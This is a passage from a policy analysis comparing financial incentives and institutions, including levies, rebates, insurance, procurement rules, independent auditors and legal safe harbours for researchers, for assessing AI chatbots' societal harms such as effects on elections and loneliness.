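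The largest developers need more cover than they can buy. Insurance Journal (2025) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. One source said the figure was much lower, but all agreed that it was far less than the potential claims. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money instead. Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement itself, according to EconoFact. Moral hazard doesn't arise when a company pays its own claims, but no insurer scrutinizes its risks either.

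The record in cybersecurity gives some reason for hope. Tech Policy Press credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a standard precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff view insurers' overall effect much less favorably. They report that insurers often brought in lawyers early to keep information out of later lawsuits, and that those lawyers sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can spread a well-known precaution while making it harder to learn anything new.

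Trout proposes changing this for catastrophic risks by having governments require a few major developers to insure against them, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual would also be well suited to funding research on a whole type of product. No developer would pay alone for the $5 million study of loneliness that saved each of five developers $2 million, but a mutual covering all five would keep the whole $10 million. However, Trout doesn't expect such a mutual to emerge without a government mandate, and the mutual too would study loneliness only if loneliness led to claims.

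### A tax equal to the harm

A tax doesn't depend on anyone suing. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that governments could correct an externality by taxing the activity that causes it. The ideal tax equals the cost that one more unit of the activity imposes on others. For the chatbot whose 50 million users each accounted for $2 of damage to public debate, the tax would be $2 per user. The developer would then bear the whole cost and would save $50 million a year by halving the damage, so it could easily justify a $5 million study of how to do that.

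*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines how such taxes might work for AI. To calculate the $2 figure, the government needs an estimate of how much the chatbot damages public debate, but that estimate was supposed to come from the developer's assessment, which the tax is meant to encourage.

Suppose the government guesses at the right tax and charges every chatbot company $2 per user. A company can cut its bill by having fewer users, but not by making its chatbot less harmful, so it has no reason to study the harm. Faivre and Cen therefore recommend taxing something that the company can still reduce. If the government instead adjusts the tax to each company's own findings, a company that discovers $4 of harm per user doubles its bill, which gives it a strong reason not to study the harm, or to use a method that finds little.

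Taxes are much easier to design for things that are already metered, such as electricity. Virginia's legislators approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The tax gives companies a reason to save electricity, but it doesn't address any effects AI has on loneliness or elections.

Even a tax set at the right level would be unsuitable for some harms. Faivre and Cen doubt that governments should tax discrimination or loss of privacy, because putting a price on these harms suggests that some amount of them is acceptable. An employer that paid $500 for each older applicant its software wrongly rejected might treat the payment as a cost of hiring.

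### Ways out of the circle

One solution is to start from a high charge and make the developer prove that it should pay less. Suppose the charge is $4 per user unless an independent study finds less harm. A developer with 50 million users that causes $2 of harm per user could cut its charge by $100 million by paying for a $5 million study. Only developers that expect to cause almost $4 of harm per user or more would refuse, so a refusal would suggest that a developer expects to cause at least that much. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because a company that has done no harm must pay until it proves that it hasn't.

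The method also needs a study that can put a dollar figure on the harm. Researchers might be able to estimate the cost of treating dependent users. But an honest estimate of the harm to public debate could be anywhere from 20 cents to $20 per user, and the company and the government would argue over every assumption.

Under a fixed rebate, the government would charge every large developer a set amount and return part of it to those that complete an approved assessment and publish the result, whatever it is. In the example, a rebate of $20 million would cover the developer's $18 million loss and leave it $2 million better off than if it hadn't done the assessment. The government wouldn't have to put a price on the harm, so the objection to pricing discrimination wouldn't apply.

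Developers offered a rebate for assessing societal risks would look for the cheapest study that qualified. Faivre and Cen see a similar danger in tax exemptions for models that score well on safety or fairness benchmarks, since a company may satisfy the formal test and change little else. Unlike these exemptions, the rebate would not reward companies for a flattering result. They could still choose a question with an easy answer, so a public agency would have to choose the questions.

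The third possibility is to tax something simple, such as revenue, and spend the money on measurement. US tobacco companies already pay fees that help finance the agency that regulates them. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites a company filing that reports Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion. A 0.1% levy on that revenue alone would have raised about $33 million. Faivre and Cen report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, was to receive at most $10 million for the 2026 financial year.

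Such a levy gives a developer no reason to do its own research, but it funds research by people who would not be harmed by a bad result. Faivre and Cen caution that the money can go elsewhere unless the law reserves it for research, and that well-funded AI companies will lobby over the details. They also note that a levy has a practical advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other bills can need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate.

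### Purchasing conditions and grants

A large customer can make an assessment a condition of its contract without proving that anyone was harmed. If the contract would earn the developer $20 million in profit, losing it would cost more than the $18 million the developer loses by assessing. Business customers already set similar conditions to protect themselves. Trout reports that developers can hardly sell to large companies without general liability and cyber insurance.

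Governments can ask for more when they buy AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to complete an impact assessment before using AI as the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency needs information from the developer to do this, and can require it in the contract. As with Canada's questionnaire, though, each assessment covers one agency's use of one system, so it would miss people rejected by several systems. A central purchasing office could look for these people on behalf of the whole government.

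A government can also use its purchasing to impose its own view of what counts as harm. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Another president could use federal contracts to require tests for racial bias. Developers may then run only the tests that the current government favours, which would leave researchers who want to follow an effect over ten years without a consistent record.

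Grants can pay directly for research on societal risks. Weil argues that liability can't provide enough safety research because everyone can use the results and it is hard to make anyone pay for them, and suggests prizes and public subsidies instead. Research on societal effects has the same problem. In October 2024 the UK government opened a grant programme for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and misinformation, with up to £200,000 for each project. That is enough for interviews, audits and data analysis, but it would provide less than £16 per participant in the loneliness trial that needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups.

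Funding alone doesn't give researchers access to developers' usage records. A developer that fears the legal consequences may refuse even a free study. Governments could therefore give subsidies, such as cheap computing power, only to developers that share suitably protected data with grant holders.

### What investors learn

Investors have a financial reason to ask about risk, and the UK's Companies Act requires listed companies to describe their principal risks in annual reports. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies for statements about AI. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

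Most of these statements contain little information. Jaworski and Sutton counted a disclosure as substantive if it described how the harm could occur and gave concrete safeguards, named systems or measurable targets. A statement that AI may affect the business doesn't qualify. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained a substantive disclosure, about a tenth of those that mentioned AI risk. Just seven reports from the whole period disclosed harm that AI had caused.

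The 4.3% is probably a little low, because the study classified each report by its most common type of passage, so a report with one detailed passage and three vague ones counted as vague. The study's sorting of risks into categories was also fairly unreliable. Even so, similar research on the United States had similar results. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of company filings mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, and that many of the statements were generic or lacked detail about safeguards.

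More detail would help investors, but not necessarily the public. The law requires companies to report dangers to themselves, so they focus on these. In the UK reports for 2025, 27.4% mentioned risks to strategy or competitiveness and 25.7% mentioned cybersecurity, while 8.5% mentioned effects on the workforce and 2.9% mentioned effects on the environment.

Shareholders can also press companies to disclose how they use AI. In February 2024 a trade union federation proposed that Apple publish a report on its use of AI and the ethical guidelines it followed. The proposal failed, but shareholders holding 37.5% of the votes cast supported it, which is a lot for a measure that management opposed. Funds that own shares in most large companies have a further reason to care about AI's societal risks, since damage to the wider economy lowers the value of their other holdings. That reason is much weaker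 for harms such as loneliness or distrust, which may never affect share prices.

### Companies with a public purpose

Some developers have written a public purpose into their legal structure. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Anthropic also has a trust meant to protect its long-term purpose. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit company. Lévesque, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares the three and concludes that all of them ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest.

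Anthropic's accounts show the pressure. The company made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and all three companies need enormous sums to train and run their models. A director is allowed to spend $5 million on a study of public debate, but will have to justify it to people who have invested billions.

Three companies are too few to show that legal structure makes no difference. Anthropic has published research on how Claude might distort users' beliefs, which an ordinary company might have kept to itself. But OpenAI has also published unwelcome results under different structures, so the effect of structure is hard to separate from that of the leaders' views.

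The law behind these structures gives outsiders little power. In Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public benefit. A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit, but it doesn't have to publish the report. Legislators could strengthen this duty at little cost by requiring publication and by requiring developers to cover effects on people who don't use their products.

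### Ranking the instruments

When harm is diffuse, delayed and hard to trace, the most useful financial incentives are those that pay for an assessment before anyone has proved it.

| Rank | Instrument | Does someone have to prove harm first? | What a bad finding costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Levy on developers that pays for independent research | No | Nothing directly, though others may use it in court |
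| 2 | Fixed charge with a rebate for assessing | No | The rebate is safe, but the legal risk remains |
| 3 | Purchasing conditions | No | Possibly the contract |
| 4 | Suits by states | Yes, for the population | Evidence for the state |
| 5 | Investor disclosure and public-benefit status | No | Possibly a lower share price |
| 6 | Insurance | Usually, through past claims | Possibly a higher premium |
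| 7 | Suits by individuals | Yes, for each person | Evidence for the plaintiff |
| 8 | Tax equal to the harm | Yes, in money | A higher tax |

The levy ranks first because it doesn't depend on developers being willing to look for societal risks. It still needs a rule that gives researchers access to data, and without that rule the rebate might achieve more. Purchasing conditions rank third, below the rebate, because they reach only developers that want the contract, but a government can introduce them without new legislation. Suits by states rank fourth because they usually begin years after the damage, although the tobacco settlement shows that they can force companies to publish what they knew.

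Investor disclosure and public-benefit status make it easier for companies to assess their effects if they already want to, but give other companies little reason to do so. Insurance and individual lawsuits depend on losses that a court would recognise. A tax equal to the harm ranks last only because nobody can yet calculate the amount, and it would rank higher for any effect that researchers learned to measure.

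No government has yet used the first two instruments to study AI's effects on society, so their ranking is based on reasoning alone. The ranking would also be very different for harm to identifiable people. When a chatbot contributes to a death, the family can sue, the insurer can record the claim, and the developer has a reason to study its other conversations with suicidal users before another family sues.

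## Whether developers are the right assessors

Most proposals for assessing AI's effects on society assume that the developer should do the work, even if someone else pays. One way to test that assumption is to ask who could find out whether a popular chatbot shifts political opinion across a country, what data they would use, and who would pay.

The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion suggests looking for a shift of about half a percentage point, which requires about 157,000 people per group. If surveying each participant cost £5, the trial would cost about £1.6 million, which governments and large developers can easily afford. Getting access to the chatbot and its users is harder.

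### What developers can do that outsiders can't

A developer could run this trial on its own product. It could ask users for consent, give a random half of them a version adjusted to be more even-handed, and survey both groups before and after an election. Outsiders can't change the chatbot that people already use, so Velez and colleagues had to build their own service. Their experiment was too small to detect a shift of half a point.

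Developers also hold the records that show how often people ask about politics, and they can test a model before anyone else has seen it. They can change the product within days of finding a problem, while a university that found the same problem could only publish it and rely on the developer to fix it.

Some scholars think the only realistic strategy is to make companies responsible for finding and reducing risks, because governments have far less expertise and money. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that developers' expertise is necessary but argues that it isn't sufficient.

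### Why developers make poor judges

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) describes several weaknesses of internal testing. Companies design tests to confirm that a product is ready for launch, not to find as many failures as possible. Their testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who may recognise manipulation where a child would see an ordinary chat. Most tests also happen before release, whereas emotional dependence develops over months.

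Meta, TikTok and Anthropic all found signs of harm in their own data, so companies can find problems when they look. They have been much less reliable at publishing what they find and acting on it. This record is more mixed than Williams and Scurrell suggest when they conclude that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety".

A developer also sees only part of the problem. If five chatbots lean towards the same party, each developer can measure the effect of its own, but none can measure their combined effect on someone who uses several. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes a similar point about Hurricane Katrina. New Orleans got a $14.5 billion flood control system after the storm, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

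The hardest objection to answer is that developers have no mandate to decide which political influence is acceptable. Suppose the trial finds that a chatbot increases its users' support for a carbon tax because it accurately explains that most households would get the money back. Some people would call that education and others undue influence. If the developer rewrites the answers to cancel the shift, it makes a political decision for millions of people who never chose it to do so.

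The essay uses four criteria for choosing an assessor, taken from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to do the work. Developers do well on capacity and technical expertise but badly on independence and representativeness. An auditor can check a developer's honesty, and a regulator can combine several developers' data, but neither can make a developer representative of the public.

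### Starting from the harm

The essay's alternative is to start from a harm and work back to its causes. It has four recommendations:

1. Policymakers map the technical and organisational causes of a particular harm.
2. Deployers assess the risks of their own uses of AI, not systemic risks.
3. Regulators rely less on companies acting alone, and require or encourage them to involve outside experts in assessing and reducing risks.
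4. Governments and companies pay for the research and facilities needed to study AI in real use.

The essay applies this approach to sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent. Model developers can block such images in their models' output, but the companies that compile training data are arguably better placed to remove existing ones, because removing an image once benefits every model trained on that data. Victims' organisations know which images to look for. Payment services and search engines can make the images less profitable and harder to find.

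The approach suits this harm because each image has a victim who can identify it. The approach is less helpful for political opinion. A map of the causes would include chatbots, social media, newspapers and political parties, and might show that chatbots matter less than people fear. A newspaper that deploys a chatbot could check whether its own tool favours a party. But if deployers don't assess systemic risks and regulators rely less on developers, somebody else has to run the national trial, and the essay doesn't assign that job to anyone.

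Working back from known harms could also miss new ones. A risk assessment written in 2020 would probably not have considered people confiding in a chatbot every night. Developers hold most of the usage records that can reveal such habits.

### Auditors with deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping developers at the centre of assessment but having independent auditors check them. Miles Brundage, the lead author, left a management job at OpenAI partly over limits on publishing. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits.

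The auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would examine the whole company, because a careful test of its best-known model can miss a riskier one that only staff or a few customers use. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor does | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
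| 1 | Tests one system for a few weeks and mostly trusts the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Spends months repeating some internal tests, reading records and interviewing staff | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Looks continuously for deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

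Brundage and colleagues call these costs very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all leading developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced ones. They consider level 4 infeasible today.

A level 2 auditor could check a developer's claim that its chatbot is politically even-handed by repeating the developer's tests, confirming that the tested model is the one the public uses, and looking for unfavourable results that the developer left out. But if the developer has never studied its effect on voters, there may be no claim to check. An auditor could criticise the omission only if a law, a standard or the developer's own policy required a study.

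The scope of the proposed audits is also narrow. It includes large-scale disinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots, but Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out structural risks such as a gradual loss of skills or changes to the economy. They focus on harm that can be linked directly to what a company did or failed to do, though they don't oppose audits of structural risks. This limit is sensible for an auditor, but it excludes much of what makes societal harm difficult to assess.

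Audits are becoming more common. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House commitment that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The deadline for hiring the auditors is 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). OpenAI has also endorsed a plan to make outside reviews compulsory (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). These plans concern the safety of models, so they may add little to the assessment of risks to elections or jobs.

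### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor can lose its independence even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Suppose it earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, writing it costs the auditor $2 million in expected income.

Financial auditing has rules against depending on one client, which often cap each client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%. Those limits would be hard to meet in AI. An auditor that worked only for the six companies that signed the White House commitment would get 17% of its income from each, if all six paid the same. It would need other kinds of work, or the limit would have to be higher.

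Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. They don't choose among these options because there is little evidence on which works best. A levy or a regulator's fund is the better choice for assessing effects on society, because insurers and business customers have little reason to pay for a study of public opinion.

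Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues want a body that sets standards, inspects audits and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The lack of a common standard weakened the first yearly audits of online platforms.

### When scores become worth chasing

Independent tests can also become less informative once developers compete on the results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of consumers over 40 months. Each developer's model has six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. Benchmark scores and consumer satisfaction are both weighted averages of these abilities, but the weights for satisfaction reflect what consumers need.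 Developers learn from past scores which abilities raise them and invest in those, so scores can overstate how well a model meets its users' needs.

Keeping the test secret is a common remedy. In the simulation, making all 13 benchmarks private narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on ten of them but widened it on three. The reason is that a private test may give different weights to the same abilities:

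change in score = sum of (ability × (private weight − public weight))

Suppose a model scores 60 for medical knowledge and 80 for reasoning, and its users' satisfaction is 65. A public medical test that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35 produces a score of 67. If the private version weights them equally, the score rises to 70. The gap between the test score and user satisfaction grows from 2 points to 5, though neither the model nor its users' satisfaction has changed.

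Dave and colleagues chose many of the simulation's weights, and they present the results as hypotheses, not findings about real markets. In the version where simple rules made the developers' decisions instead of language models, two of the three exceptions disappeared when the simulation started with a different set of benchmarks. Still, a secret test of political even-handedness could fail in the same way. If scores depended mostly on factual knowledge, a well-informed model could score highly while favouring one party.

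Dave and colleagues also tried letting the evaluator sell extra attempts and early access to developers. Extra attempts inflate scores even when nobody cheats, because the best of ten equally good attempts typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Selling access slightly widened the gap between score and satisfaction in both simulation runs where language models made the decisions, but two runs are too few to show how large the effect is.

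The simulation compares models' scores with how well they serve their users, and it doesn't include harms such as job losses. A chatbot that told voters what they wanted to hear could satisfy all of them and still damage an election, so evaluators need evidence beyond scores and user satisfaction to assess risks to society.

### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Outside researchers can investigate a chatbot without the developer's payment or approval, but they take legal and practical risks. To test whether a chatbot treats voters differently depending on their party, a researcher might open hundreds of accounts and pose as supporters of different parties. The developer could decide that this violates its terms of service and close the accounts or threaten to sue.

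The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes legal and technical safe harbours for researchers. The legal one would shield good-faith research from some liability, and the technical one would stop companies from penalising researchers through their accounts. In return, researchers would have to protect users' privacy and avoid causing harm. Developers could commit to both safe harbours now, without a new law.

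Company policies and US Department of Justice safeguards already protect researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software. AI research has nothing comparable, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The US Copyright Office has clarified that some common testing techniques may not break a law against bypassing digital locks, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* stresses that it granted no exemption. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a voluntary framework that companies can use to authorise good-faith testing (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice also protects some outside evaluators, but only from the developers that signed it.

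Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours with conditions. If a law protected auditors from all liability and also reduced the liability of developers that passed an audit, a victim might have nobody to sue.

A legal safe harbour would take very little to provide and would help researchers find out how a chatbot answers questions about politics. But to learn how many voters ask such questions, and what those voters believe a month later, researchers also need usage records and the consent of real users, so legal protection is no substitute for access to data.

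### Public institutes and funded academics

A public institute can study questions that no company would pay to answer. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. The £1.6 million trial would cost less than 3% of that budget. Tests by the institute and its American counterpart have found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models.

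The institute has also studied political effects. It worked with the University of Oxford on the experiments in which AI models out-persuaded champion debaters. In its survey of the British public, about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information in the week before the 2024 general election. In Anthropic's American records, only about 0.5% of conversations concerned elections or voting. The two figures can both be accurate, and an assessor needs both, because the survey counts people and the records count conversations. One conversation in that week was enough to put a voter in the 13%.

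The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises the UK institute for concentrating on models instead of the settings where people use them. This criticism is fair for the UK institute's joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, which relied mainly on standard industry benchmarks for weapons, hacking and programming. It is less fair for the persuasion experiments, which measured changes in people's views, although they did so in conversations the researchers had arranged, not in everyday use of a commercial chatbot.

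The institute would need developers' cooperation to study everyday use, and that cooperation is mostly voluntary. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to the next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one, even if taxpayers pay its staff. Legislators could remove that pressure by giving the institute a right to the usage data.

Government funding causes a different problem when the subject is politics, because ministers would have an interest in finding a chatbot biased if it made voters less favourable to the governing party. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors, partly to avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution. They also doubt that governments can recruit enough experts. A research council independent of ministers could reduce both problems by paying university researchers, whom ministers neither choose nor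 employ.

### Dividing the work

| Assessor | What it could learn about political opinion | Who would pay | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its chatbot's effect on its own users | The developer | Other chatbots and people who don't use any |
| Deployer | Whether its own tool favours a party | The deployer | The combined effect of many tools |
| Independent auditor | Whether the developer's claims are true | Usually the developer | Effects the developer never had to study |
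| Researchers with a safe harbour | How the chatbot answers political questions | Universities or foundations | How many voters ask, and what they later believe |
| Public institute or funded academics | The effect of several chatbots on a population | Taxpayers or a levy | Whatever developers refuse to share |

The arguments favour letting developers supply the data and run the product, while somebody else chooses the question and interprets the results. For the election trial, an independent research council would choose the question and fund the work from a levy on large developers. University researchers would design the trial and publish their plan before it began. Each developer would have to invite its users, assign those who agreed to different versions of its chatbot, and share suitably protected results. An auditor would check that the versions matched the developer's description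 and that no results were missing. The researchers would publish their findings, and elected politicians would decide whether new rules were needed.

Developers would still test models before release and fix problems they noticed, because waiting for a public trial would leave users exposed to them. Deployers would still check their own tools. The main drawback of involving so many organisations is that each can blame another for a delay. The law should therefore give developers a deadline for supplying data and make them responsible for acting on a clear result, whoever produced it.

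This arrangement would work less well for models that anyone can download, since their developers can't invite users they don't know or assign them to different versions. A trial that starts during one election campaign could only inform the next. Small countries would need to pool their results, since a trial with 314,000 participants would be impossible in a country like Iceland, which has fewer than 300,000 voters. If the trial found that a chatbot had made people more favourable to a carbon tax by explaining it accurately, politicians would still disagree about whether that was harmful, and many would have a stake in the answer.
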